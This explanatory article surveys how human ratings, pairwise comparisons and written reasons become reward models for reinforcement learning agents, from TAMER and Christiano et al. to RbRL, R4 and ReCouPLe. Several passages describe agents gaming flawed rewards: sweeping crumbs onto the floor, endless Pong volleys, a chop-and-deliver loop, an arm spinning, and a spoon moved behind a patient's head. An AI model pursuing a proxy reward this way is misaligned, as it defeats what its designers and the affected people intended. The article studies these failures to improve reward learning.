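# Human ratings, comparisons and written reasons as reward signals for reinforcement learning

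## Replacing or supplementing the environment's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot's surroundings, and after each action it receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. In the textbook setting, the environment computes the reward from a formula that someone wrote beforehand. For many tasks nobody can write a good formula, and for others the formula yields so little reward early on that the agent hardly learns. For about two decades, researchers have therefore asked people to judge the agent's behaviour and have turned the judgments into reward that either replaces the formula's reward or is added to it.

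### What an agent learns from

At each time step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the environment moves to a new state and issues a reward. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A recorded sequence of states and actions is a trajectory, and a short piece of one is a clip. The agent tries to maximise the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a trajectory, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less:

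return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 200 adds about 121 to the return if it arrives after 50 steps and about 73 if it arrives after 100. Because the return includes future rewards, an agent can learn to accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. But the learning algorithm then has to work out which of many earlier actions produced the gain.

Learning from the environment's reward is hard when that reward is sparse and delayed. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of chess, where a win earns +1, a loss earns −1, and every move that does not end the game earns 0. A blunder on move ten and a good reply on move eleven both earn 0, so the agent needs a great many games before the difference between them shows up in its results.

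A reward can also be frequent but measure the wrong thing. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a robot cleaning a table or scrambling an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensors, and a simple function that roughly captures the goal often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what anyone wanted. If the robot is rewarded whenever its camera sees no crumbs, it earns as much by sweeping them onto the floor as by cleaning them up.

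An agent whose reward is correct but sparse needs help reaching its goal, while an agent whose reward is wrong needs a different goal.

### A kitchen with three cooks

A simulated kitchen based on the video game *Overcooked* shows both difficulties. *Asynchronous Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Tan and Amato, 2022) describes it, and *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) later uses it to study human feedback. Three cooks, each an agent with its own policy, share a seven-by-seven grid with one tomato, one lettuce, one onion, two plates, two cutting boards and a delivery cell marked with a star. They have to deliver a salad of all three vegetables as quickly as possible, and they start without knowing the recipe.

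A cook can move in four directions or stay put. It picks things up, puts them down, chops and delivers by moving against the relevant cell. Chopping a vegetable takes three time steps, and only chopped vegetables can go on a plate. Each cook sees only the five-by-five square around itself. To make learning easier, the designers added macro-actions, ready-made sequences such as "get the onion" or "go to the cutting board". An episode ends when the cooks deliver the right salad or after 200 time steps.

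The cooks share one reward. Wang and colleagues list +200 for the correct salad, +10 for chopping a vegetable, −0.1 for every time step and −5 for any wrong delivery in their appendix, but their main text gives the penalty for a wrong delivery as −50. *ToMacVF* (2025), a paper on a different learning method in the same kind of kitchen, uses the same +10 and +200 rewards and the same 200-step limit.

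This reward is sparse. A team that chops all three vegetables and delivers the salad at step 60 collects 30 + 200 − 6 = 224, before discounting. A team that chops everything and then wanders until time runs out collects 10. Neither team is rewarded for the steps between chopping and delivery, which are putting the three vegetables on one plate and carrying it to the star. All three cooks receive the 200 for delivery, even if one of them did nothing to help.

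The unsettled penalty for a wrong delivery, either −5 or −50, could also determine whether the reward encourages pointless work. After a wrong delivery, the simulator returns the item to where it started, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether a chopped tomato comes back raw. If it does, a cook could repeatedly chop it for +10 and deliver it alone for −5, gaining a small net reward from each loop shorter than 50 steps without ever making a salad. With a penalty of −50, the net reward for each loop would be strongly negative.

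### One clip, three judgments

Suppose a person watches a clip in which the red cook and the blue cook both head for the onion and block each other, while the green cook waits beside a chopped tomato.

- As a rating, the person might give the clip 2 out of 5.
- A comparison needs another clip, say one in which red fetches the onion while blue fetches a plate. The person picks that one as the better of the two.
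- As a written reason, the person might add: "The other clip is better because the cooks split the work. Here red and blue both went for the onion and nobody got a plate."

The rating is a number on a fixed scale, and it is useful only as long as the person means the same thing by a 2 in the first hour and in the third. The comparison avoids that difficulty but doesn't record how much better the preferred clip is. Christiano and colleagues also let people call two clips equally good or impossible to compare, and discarded the pairs that people couldn't compare. Neither a rating nor a comparison identifies the onion as the problem. A learning algorithm has to infer that from many judgments, and may fail to, whereas the written reason states it. But an algorithm can use a number directly, while a sentence must first be converted into numbers.

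A comment, such as "Red should be the one to get the onion", differs slightly from a written reason because it is not tied to a comparison. People can also teach in many other ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 141 papers, includes demonstrations, corrections and facial expressions.

### Three uses of the human signal

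Whatever form the judgments take, there are three things a designer can do with the reward that comes out of them. Write R for the environment reward, H for the reward derived from people and w for a weight:

- **Replacement:** the agent learns from H alone.
- **Addition:** the agent learns from R + w·H, with w fixed or following a schedule set in advance.
- **Checked addition:** the agent learns from R + w·H, and w rises or falls according to what happens to the return under R.

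Researchers developed methods for replacing the environment's reward in complex tasks before methods for supplementing it. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) introduced the TAMER framework ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"). A person watches the agent live and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. A supervised learner predicts how the person would respond to any action in any state. The agent takes the action with the best predicted response, without adding up predicted approval over future steps as an ordinary reinforcement learner would. Knox and Stone reasoned that a trainer who approves of an action has already considered where it leads, so the key press works as a label on the action itself.

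In Mountain Car, a standard test in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the agent took a new action about every 150 milliseconds, faster than anyone can react. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each key press over the actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

In Tetris, nine human trainers brought their agents to an average of about 66 cleared lines per game by the third game. The best automatic methods cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after thousands of games. In Mountain Car, human-trained agents also did better at first, but a well-tuned conventional learner caught up after about five episodes. The environment's reward served only to measure the human-trained agents' performance.

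A live trainer is impractical when an agent needs thousands of hours of experience. Christiano and colleagues instead showed people pairs of clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and fitted a neural network, the reward model, to their choices. The agent learned from the reward model by ordinary reinforcement learning while people continued to compare new clips. People judged less than one percent of the agent's interactions with its environment. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do backflips, a behaviour for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons in under an hour. In the Atari game Q*bert, however, the agent trained on real human feedback never got past the first level. Each of the human-feedback curves on the standard tasks comes from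 a single training run.

Language models have also made replacement the use that most people now associate with human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic method. Developers train a model to follow instructions, collect human preferences between its answers and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against that reward model. They use this method for qualities that are hard to specify, such as tone. For answers that a program can check, they run a separate stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

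Knox and Stone combined human reward with the environment's reward because TAMER agents learn fast and then level off. Their 2010 paper describes the environment reward as "poor yet flawless" and the human signal as "rich yet flawed". The environment reward is flawless only because they define optimal behaviour by it, an assumption that Christiano and colleagues doubt for a table-cleaning robot. Knox and Stone tried eight ways of combining the two signals in Mountain Car. The simplest was R + w·H, where R is the environment reward, H is the human signal, and the weight w is multiplied by 0.98 after every episode, so that it halves about every 34 episodes. They wanted the human signal to fade so that the environment reward alone would eventually determine the best policy. Another method used potential-based shaping, which rewards the agent only for changes in a score attached to each state.

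Written instructions can also supplement the environment's reward. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) describes an agent that played the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and earned reward, on top of the game's points, for completing written instructions.

Fading the weight on human advice reduces the influence of good and bad advice alike. Checked addition is meant to distinguish between them. In the kitchen environment, Wang and colleagues measure whether the cooks' performance under the environment reward improved after each round of training, then raise or lower the weight of the newest human reward term accordingly.

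The choice of method matters when the trainer and the formula disagree. If a trainer wrongly believes that the salad has no onion, replacement teaches the cooks to make the wrong salad, and nothing in their training can correct them. Under addition, the outcome depends on how large w is and how quickly it shrinks. Under checked addition, w should fall as soon as the deliveries start to fail. Another trainer might want the cooks to keep the middle of the kitchen clear even if the salad comes a little later, and be right about something that the formula leaves out. Replacement can teach this habit. Under a fading addition, the cooks will probably learn it and then lose it, and under checked addition, the slower salads will count against the advice and lower w. Checked addition therefore protects against bad feedback only to the extent that the environment reward is already the right goal, so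 it is a poor remedy for a wrong reward, though it suits a sparse one.

Authors often blur these uses, largely because "shaping" has more than one meaning. In animal training, shaping means rewarding closer and closer approximations of the desired behaviour, and Knox and Stone used the word that way in 2009. Reinforcement learning researchers more often mean an extra reward added to the environment reward, which Knox and Stone noted in a footnote that TAMER does not use. Wang and colleagues write that Christiano and colleagues used human preferences to "shape the reward function", although the agent in that work had no environment reward. Wang and colleagues also move between uses in describing their own method. An early equation simply adds the human term to the environment reward, and the weights and the check appear a few pages later. Metz and colleagues distinguish more clearly between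 work in which feedback speeds up or improves an agent's learning and work in which no environment reward is available.

Replacing the environment's reward is easy to confuse with supplementing it, because a replacement can also do the job of a shaping reward. In the driving game Enduro, an agent has trouble discovering by chance how to overtake. In a study by Christiano and colleagues, people judging clips favoured any progress towards passing another car, and the agent that learned from their judgments beat one that learned from the game's own score with a comparable algorithm. Still, a finding about one use of feedback does not carry over to the other. If comments help cooking agents that also receive +200 for a salad, it remains open whether the comments could have taught them to make a salad without that reward.

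### From judgment to reward

There are two main ways to turn what people say into the number H. One is to fit a reward model. Christiano and colleagues collected hundreds or thousands of judgments, trained a neural network to reproduce them, and used it to score behaviour that nobody had judged. The other is to give a person's words to a language model and have it write an explicit reward term, such as a penalty that grows with the red cook's distance from the onion. This can take as little as one sentence from the person, and anyone can read the term to see what it rewards. But the term can reward behaviour the person never intended. For example, a cook can avoid this penalty just by standing next to the onion. A reward model can pick up preferences that people would struggle to put into words, but it needs many more judgments and is hard to inspect. Either kind of H can be added to the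 environment's reward or replace it. Knox and Stone fitted a model of their trainers and added it.

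## Learning a reward model from comparisons and ratings

A reward model gives a number for each action in each state. People judge whole clips rather than individual steps, so the model is fitted to find step-by-step rewards that would explain their judgments.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues run these steps side by side until training ends:

1. The current policy acts in the environment, and the system stores the trajectories.
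2. An algorithm cuts pairs of clips from the stored trajectories and shows them to a person.
3. The person picks the better clip or calls the two equal.
4. A supervised learning algorithm adjusts the reward model to fit all the comparisons so far.
5. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the reward model's scores, and the changed policy produces new trajectories.

People answer most of the questions early. After twice as many time steps, Christiano and colleagues asked about half as many questions per unit of time. They never stopped asking, though, and one of their experiments shows why. They collected all the comparisons at the beginning and none later, so the policy soon reached situations that nobody had judged, where the reward model's scores were little better than guesses. In Pong, this sometimes produced agents that avoided losing points but never tried to score,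 and that kept up the same volley indefinitely. (This is a case of over-optimisation, in which the score under the reward model keeps rising while the behaviour gets worse.)

Human time is scarce, so it also matters which pairs people compare. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models on different random samples of the comparisons, drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed, and kept the pairs on which the three models disagreed most. On some tasks, however, random pairs worked better. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) instead uses one network and estimates the uncertainty only in its last layer. Its method for choosing pairs balances those whose outcome the model can't predict against those made up of strong candidates. On a two-dimensional mathematical test function, giving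 the two equal weight required the fewest questions.

Christiano and colleagues also discarded a lot of experience. They used learning algorithms that train only on recent trajectories, because older ones carry rewards from an outdated reward model. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead recomputes the reward for every stored step each time the reward model changes, so the policy can learn from all the stored experience.

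PEBBLE's other change is to let the agent explore before people judge any clips. During this period, the agent earns reward for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. (The reward is the logarithm of the distance to the k-th nearest stored state.) An untrained agent moves at random, which gives people little basis for choosing between two clips. After exploration, the clips show varied and more coherent behaviour. Lee and colleagues report that the two changes together beat earlier preference-based methods on simulated walking and robot-arm tasks.

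### The Bradley-Terry model and its loss

Step 4 needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Write S(A) for the sum of the reward model's outputs over clip A. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that a person prefers A to B with probability

P(A over B) = exp S(A) / (exp S(A) + exp S(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(S(A) − S(B))))

In the original 1952 version, as Lambert sets it out, each item has a positive strength, and its probability of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score gives the formula above. The Elo system in chess is closely related and uses the difference between two players' ratings to predict who wins.

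The reward model's parameters are chosen well if they make the observed choices probable. The standard measure of fit is the cross-entropy loss, added up over all comparisons:

loss = −[μ ln P(A over B) + (1 − μ) ln P(B over A)]

Here μ is 1 if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and 0.5 if they called the clips equal.

Suppose the rewards add up to 2.0 over clip A and 1.0 over clip B. The predicted probability that a person chooses A is 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the person chooses A, the loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −ln 0.27 = 1.31. Training then raises the total for the chosen clip and lowers the total for the other. The size of the gradient on each total equals the predicted probability of the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so less expected choices change the reward model more.

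Each comparison pushes the predicted reward of every step in a clip up or down equally, because the formula depends only on the sum of those rewards. It therefore takes hundreds of comparisons to distinguish a step such as the collision over the onion from the others. Over that many comparisons, the pushes roughly cancel for steps that appear equally often in chosen and rejected clips. Collisions appear mostly in rejected clips, so their predicted reward falls.

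People sometimes choose the wrong clip by mistake, however obvious the answer is, and the formula makes too little allowance for this. If the totals differ by 5, it predicts the better clip with probability 0.993, so one careless click produces a loss of 5.0. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random, which replaces P with 0.9P + 0.05 and caps the loss for any one comparison at about 3.0.

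For language models, developers use the same formula with two answers to one prompt in place of two clips. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, point out that if the reward is a weighted sum of features of the answer, the procedure is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Developers usually discard the strength of a preference. Lambert describes early work in which people marked their choices on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring one answer to strongly preferring the other, and the developers then reduced each mark to a win or loss.

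### What comparisons leave undetermined

The formula uses only the difference between the two totals, so anything added equally to both cancels out. For example, adding 0.5 to the reward for every step raises the total for every 20-step clip by 10, so the predicted probabilities for pairs of these clips stay the same. The old and new reward models therefore can't be distinguished using comparisons between clips of equal length, however many are collected.

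That is harmless when all episodes last equally long, but in the kitchen an episode ends as soon as the cooks deliver the right salad. Suppose the reward model gives 20 for the delivery and 0 for everything else. A team that delivers at step 60 collects 20, and a team that wanders about until step 200 collects nothing. With the extra 0.5 per step, the first team collects 20 + 30 = 50 and the second collects 100. The best policy is now to finish the salad, hold on to it, and deliver it at step 200 for 120. These totals are undiscounted. With γ = 0.99, the first two become about 34 and 43, so wandering still earns more than prompt delivery. Subtracting a constant can instead favor short episodes. If a robot's fall ends the episode and every step has a negative reward, falling over at once may be the best policy.

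*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) proves that when trajectories can differ in length, even unlimited comparisons may not recover a reward with the right optimal policies. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) addresses this by treating a finished episode as continuing forever in an end state where each step earns exactly 0. If some clips run into that end state, a constant added to the reward for ordinary steps no longer cancels out when clips are compared. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also finds that labeling suitably chosen pairs of clips reduces the problem.

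Christiano and colleagues shifted the rewards to have a mean of zero, which sets the additive constant by convention rather than from human feedback. This choice could do no harm because they had also removed variable-length episodes. They removed them because an episode that ends whenever the robot falls gives away part of the task.

This problem mostly doesn't arise with language models, because each answer usually gets a single score, and adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which answer is best.

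We can measure how much two clips differ in total reward only because people's choices are inconsistent. A difference of 1 means that people choose the better clip 73% of the time. If they always chose the clip with the higher total, their choices would reveal only the order of the clips. Knox and colleagues list noise-free preferences as another case in which the right reward may be impossible to recover.

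They also doubt that people judge clips by adding up rewards. Suppose nobody chops or delivers anything in two ten-step clips from the kitchen. The total environment reward for each clip is ten times −0.1, or −1, so the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that people will choose each one half the time. But if a cook carries the finished plate ten steps closer to the star in one clip and ten steps further away in the other, nearly anyone would prefer the first.

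Knox and colleagues propose replacing the sum with regret, which measures how far a clip falls short of the best possible play. In an environment without chance, it is

regret = V(start) − (sum of rewards + V(end))

where V is the return that the best policy could still collect from a given state. Say V(start) is 190 in both clips. It ends at 191 in the first, which gives a regret of 190 − (−1 + 191) = 0, and at 189 in the second, which gives a regret of 2. The logistic formula applied to that difference predicts that 88% of people choose the first clip. On preferences that Knox and colleagues collected in a grid world, regret predicted people's choices better than the sum did and led to better policies. Regret has its own weak spot, since it assumes that people can recognise good play when they see it, and computing it requires an estimate of V.

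If people judge by regret but a designer fits a model that assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted "reward" is in theory a score for how much worse each action is than the best available one. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* suggests that this may be why the summed-reward model still yields good policies from such judgments.

### Ratings as ordered classes

A rating can show that two clips are both terrible, while a comparison can only show which is better or that they're equal. But training the reward model to reproduce ratings as total rewards wrongly treats a clip rated 4 as twice as rewarding as a clip rated 2. Even exact totals can be hard to learn from. When Christiano and colleagues fitted the reward model to the true total reward for each clip, comparisons still worked much better on the simulated robots, probably because the totals varied so much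 in size. On Atari games, where they had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither method was consistently better.

According to Lambert, developers of language models mostly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary data. Some datasets, however, such as NVIDIA's HelpSteer2-Preference, are designed to include both. Developers can also convert ratings into comparisons by pairing the highest-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

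Rating-based reinforcement learning (RbRL) uses the ratings directly. *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning* (White, Wu and colleagues, 2024) treats them as ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good", and fits the reward model as follows.

First they compute each rated clip's return under the current reward model and rescale the returns so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. Then they place boundaries between the classes so that the proportions match the rater's. If a person has called four of ten clips bad, three neutral and three good, the lower boundary goes halfway between the fourth- and fifth-lowest predicted returns and the upper one halfway between the seventh and eighth. A harsh rater and a generous one thus get different boundaries. Write G for a clip's rescaled return and bᵢ and bᵢ₊₁ for the edges of class i. The probability that the person puts the clip in class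 i is proportional to

exp(−k (G − bᵢ)(G − bᵢ₊₁))

with k set by the designer to reflect how noisy the ratings are. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the class that the person actually chose.

With boundaries at 0.4 and 0.7 and k = 30, a clip with a rescaled return of 0.5 has probabilities of 0.11 for bad, 0.87 for neutral and 0.02 for good. The loss is 0.14 if the rater chose neutral and 3.7 if the rater chose good.

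White and colleagues write that each class's probability peaks when the return is in the middle of the class. This is roughly right for the inner classes, so the loss pulls the predicted returns of neutral clips together even if the person thought some were clearly better. It isn't true of the two outer classes. In the example, the probability of "good" is 0.94 at a return of 0.85, the middle of that class, and rises above 0.99 at a return of 1.

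The number of classes also matters. When one of the paper's authors rated clips of a simulated running robot using two to eight classes, three to seven worked better than two or eight. With simulated ratings, more classes helped on one task and hurt on another.

### R4: fitting the order of the ratings

R4, short for Ranked Return Regression for RL, drops the boundaries altogether. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, start from the observation that if you take one clip from each class, you know the correct order of those clips. Training draws such a set, computes each clip's return under the reward model, ranks the returns from 0 upwards, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

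loss = average of (predicted rank − rating)²

Suppose a person rates three clips neutral (1), good (2) and bad (0), and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.67. It would be zero if the first and third clips swapped places in the model's ranking.

A reward model can't be trained by gradient descent on ordinary ranks, because a small change in the model usually leaves every rank unchanged. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change smoothly with the returns. For example, returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5 have ordinary ranks of 1, 0 and 2, and Kharyal and colleagues give their soft ranks as 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. They draw 64 sets for each update because a single set gives an unreliable gradient.

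This loss doesn't pull clips of the same class towards one value, and the rater can add or merge classes during training. Fine distinctions between bad clips are useful while the agent still performs poorly. Later, the rater can put all of those clips into one class called "low".

Kharyal and colleagues prove that a reward model has the lowest loss exactly when it puts every pair of differently rated clips in the right order. The proof assumes error-free ratings, a network able to represent the person's true reward, and sufficiently accurate ranks. The result is modest, because many reward models can order the rated clips correctly and still differ in the size of the gaps between them, in how they score clips within a class, and in how they score behaviour that nobody has rated. These models may also have different optimal policies.

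Even when some ratings are wrong, R4 still recovers the right order of clips as long as better clips get higher ratings on average. In a test on a simulated double pendulum, Kharyal and colleagues moved a share of the ratings up or down by one class. R4 did about as well with 80% of the ratings changed as RbRL did with 10% changed.

### Counting human effort

Papers usually give each method the same number of queries (questions put to the judge), but some queries take more work than others. A person watches 1,000 clips to answer 1,000 rating queries and 2,000 clips to answer 1,000 comparisons. Kharyal and colleagues acknowledge that this is true of their own experiments.

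Comparing two clips took less than twice as long as rating one, on average, in a study by White and colleagues. The 20 participants spent 30 minutes on each task, in random order, and gave about 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute. At that pace, 1,000 ratings take 71 minutes and 1,000 comparisons take 115, about 60% more. For the running robot, where the two clips often looked alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. These figures don't carry over easily to other studies. The contractors hired by Christiano and colleagues answered a typical comparison in three to five seconds, about as long as White's participants took to rate a single clip.

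Christiano and colleagues found that the reward model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame. They also found that very short clips saved little time because people first had to work out what was going on.

A rating can also carry more information than a comparison. Ten ratings that split into four bad, three neutral and three good imply an order for 33 pairs of clips, while ten comparisons order at most ten pairs. The 33 aren't independent pieces of evidence, but they help to explain how a method based on ratings can do well on a small budget. Giving both methods the same number of queries therefore favours ratings in this respect, although it allows more time for comparisons.

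Equal time is the fairer rule, and White and colleagues used it. RbRL did about as well as learning from comparisons on the running robot and at least as well on a swimming one, although participants could only rate clips as good or bad. RbRL's lead is clearer in a separate plot of the three most successful participants, but this is weak evidence because they were chosen by their results. In a questionnaire, participants found comparing more demanding and more discouraging than rating, but showed no preference when asked which they liked more.

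### How R4 compares with other methods

Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 on six simulated tasks against RbRL, PEBBLE, SURF (which adds data augmentation to learning from comparisons) and QPA (which draws its queries from the policy's recent behaviour). All methods had the same number of queries. No person took part, and a program computed the online ratings and preferences from the environment reward, which the agents never received. The table shows the average final return under that reward over five runs.

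| Task | R4 | RbRL | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walk | 737 | 77 | 246 | 367 | 627 |
| Walker, stand | 594 | 239 | 154 | 293 | 215 |
| Cheetah, run | 748 | 111 | 464 | 496 | 502 |
| Quadruped, walk | 501 | 438 | 107 | 142 | 59 |
| Quadruped, run | 451 | 467 | 215 | 120 | 63 |
| Humanoid, stand | 537 | 5 | 30 | 5 | 6 |

R4 has the highest average on five of the six tasks. Kharyal and colleagues claim that it achieves significantly higher final returns than all four other methods on four tasks and learns significantly faster on three, but their own figures don't fully support this. They set a threshold of p < 0.0125 because they make four comparisons per task. For speed of learning, measured by the area under the learning curve, R4 meets that threshold against all four methods only on the humanoid task.

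The p-values for final returns meet the threshold on four tasks, but they look too small for five runs. On the walking task, R4 scored 737 ± 173 and QPA scored 627 ± 199, with a reported p-value of 0.005. If those spreads describe five runs each, the same test gives about 0.4. The published p-values are consistent with roughly 50 measurements per method, so the tests probably treated several episodes from the same run as independent. The humanoid result is convincing whether the test counts runs or episodes, and the others are promising.

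A better policy didn't always come with a more accurate reward model. On the cheetah task, PEBBLE's reward model ranked trajectories much more like the environment reward did (an agreement score of 0.88, against 0.60 for R4, where 1 is perfect), but R4's agent performed far better. Each agreement score is based on trajectories from that method's own agent, which may explain part of the difference between the scores.

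The simulated judge was also unusually good, since it never made a mistake and sorted behaviour into 10 to 17 classes, depending on the task and the stage of training. When Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose their own scales, the participants used 4 to 12 classes, put very different numbers of clips in each, and often gave different ratings to clips with similar environment returns.

In that study, people rated recorded clips of a robot arm reaching for a target and of a one-legged hopping robot, and each reward model learned from 100 of one person's ratings. R4 beat RbRL on both tasks, with average returns of −28 against −45 for the arm and 1,410 against 724 for the hopper. Participants reported a low workload, but none of them gave comparisons. The study also did not include PEBBLE, SURF or QPA, so the evidence for R4's advantage over methods that learn from comparisons comes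 entirely from simulated judgments.

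## What written reasons add to a comparison

When the winning clips in a set of comparisons share several features, a reward model can reproduce every choice by rewarding any one of those features, including one that nobody cares about. Researchers call this error causal confusion. A written reason can prevent it by naming the feature that decided the choice.

### Why the deciding feature stays hidden

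Suppose a robot crosses a room twice. In clip A it arrives early and stays well away from the furniture, and in clip B it arrives late and brushes past a chair. A person picks A because of the chair. Each clip is scored 1 or 0 for speed and for clearance, so A gets 1 on both and B gets 0 on both. The reward is a weighted sum of the two scores. The table shows what three reward models predict for this pair and for a new pair, in which one clip is fast but close to the furniture and the other is slow but clear of it.

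| Weight on speed | Weight on clearance | Chance of choosing A over B | Chance of choosing fast and close over slow and clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

All three models have a loss of 0.13 on the first pair, and a thousand more pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. If both weights start at zero, gradient descent raises them equally. The robot then learns to give up clearance for speed, although the person never asked for speed.

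High accuracy on new comparisons doesn't rule this out, as Tien, He and colleagues showed on three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). They trained their reward models on 52,326 comparisons, which a program had labeled using the true reward. On a task where an arm must reach a target, the model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the policy trained on it succeeded only 10% of the time, against 83% for a policy trained on the true reward. The arm had learned to fold up and spin. The reward model gave this spinning policy a return of 45.0 and the good policy only 3.4, so the failure came from the reward model, not from reinforcement learning.

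Part of the problem was inputs unrelated to the true reward, such as joint angles and angular velocities. When Tien and colleagues removed them, performance improved greatly. On a second task, where a robot feeds a patient, nearly all the recorded trajectories approached the mouth from the front. The reward model learned the signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of the distance, so the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

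These reward models had learned from comparisons collected in advance. If people had kept comparing clips during training, as they did in Christiano and colleagues' experiments, someone could have marked down the spinning arm once it appeared. But this method can correct each bad behavior only after it appears. A written reason such as "it kept clear of the chair" can make clear at the first comparison why the person preferred one clip.

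*PREDILECT* (Holk, Marta and Leite, 2024) lets people add an optional explanation to each choice and uses a language model with no task-specific training to interpret it. The model matches the explanation to a list of features prepared beforehand, which later methods do not need, and picks out the stretches of the trajectory where each feature mattered.

### ReCouPLe: a reason as a direction

ReCouPLe, a method that Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, introduced in March 2026, represents a reason as a direction in space. It works as follows:

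1. A pretrained language model, whose parameters stay fixed, turns the description of the task into a vector θ and the reason into a vector ψ.
2. A second network, the trajectory encoder, turns each clip into a vector φ with the same number of dimensions. This is the only part that training changes.
3. The algorithm splits φ into a part that lies along the reason, φ∥ = (φ·ψ / |ψ|²) ψ, and a remainder, φ⊥ = φ − φ∥.
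4. It multiplies each part by the task vector. This gives two rewards, r∥ = φ∥·θ and r⊥ = φ⊥·θ, which add up to the clip's total reward, φ·θ.
5. Training adjusts the encoder so that r∥ alone predicts the person's choice, while r⊥ is as similar as possible for the two clips.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the reason "it kept clear of the chair" is ψ = (1, 0), the task is θ = (0.6, 0.8), and the encoder currently gives (3, 2) for clip A and (1, 1) for clip B. The total rewards are 3.4 and 1.4, a difference of 2.0, of which 1.2 lies along the reason and 0.8 does not. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model uses the whole 2.0 and predicts A with probability 0.88. ReCouPLe predicts A from only the 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77 and a loss of 0.26. The strict version of the method also adds a weighted penalty of 0.8² = 0.64 for the unexplained 0.8. Training therefore increases the 1.2 and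 shrinks the 0.8 toward zero.

The looser version requires only that the gap along the reason be larger than the other gap, and adds the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss on the total reward. It suits clips that differ in several important ways. Both versions also penalise the encoder if r∥ makes up too large a share of the reward, because otherwise the encoder could drop everything the reason leaves out.

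New clips need no reasons. The trained encoder scores them by the total, φ·θ.

Written out, r∥ equals (φ·ψ)(ψ·θ)/|ψ|², so a reason affects the reward only to the extent that its vector overlaps with the task's. Hwang and colleagues do not discuss this consequence. "The cube is larger" presumably overlaps well with a task description that mentions the larger cube. A reason about something the description never mentions might overlap very little, and the encoder would then have to exaggerate differences along the reason's vector to produce any preference at all.

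### How well the direction works

Hwang and colleagues built four robot tasks in which an arm has to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes. During training, the larger cube was always red in two of the tasks and always blue in the other two. The test swapped the colours, so a reward model that had learned to rely on colour would choose the wrong cube. A program made the comparisons and always gave the cube's larger size as the reason.

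They compared ReCouPLe with three alternatives: a separate Bradley-Terry model for each task, a single Bradley-Terry model for all the tasks, and reason-feature preference (RFP). RFP adds a loss that makes the chosen clip score higher along the reason, but it doesn't stop other features from influencing the total score. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model predicted correctly after the colour swap, where guessing gives 50%. The shared models learned from two tasks in the first two columns and from all four in the last two. The inputs were either numbers describing the cubes or camera images.

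| Method | Pick-up task, numbers | Pick-up task, images | Average of four tasks, numbers | Average of four tasks, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, one per task | 54.0 | 16.7 | 80.6 | 32.3 |
| Bradley-Terry, shared | 60.0 | 16.7 | 86.4 | 70.5 |
| RFP | 62.0 | 29.0 | 85.0 | 88.9 |
| ReCouPLe, strict | 82.0 | 70.7 | 87.8 | 98.5 |
| ReCouPLe, loose | 63.3 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 |

The scores far below 50 show causal confusion most clearly, since the models that learned from images were mostly choosing by colour, and reasons helped most there. With numbers as input and four tasks, the strict version's lead over the shared Bradley-Terry model shrinks to 1.4 points and the loose version falls behind it, so a varied set of tasks can provide much of the same benefit as reasons.

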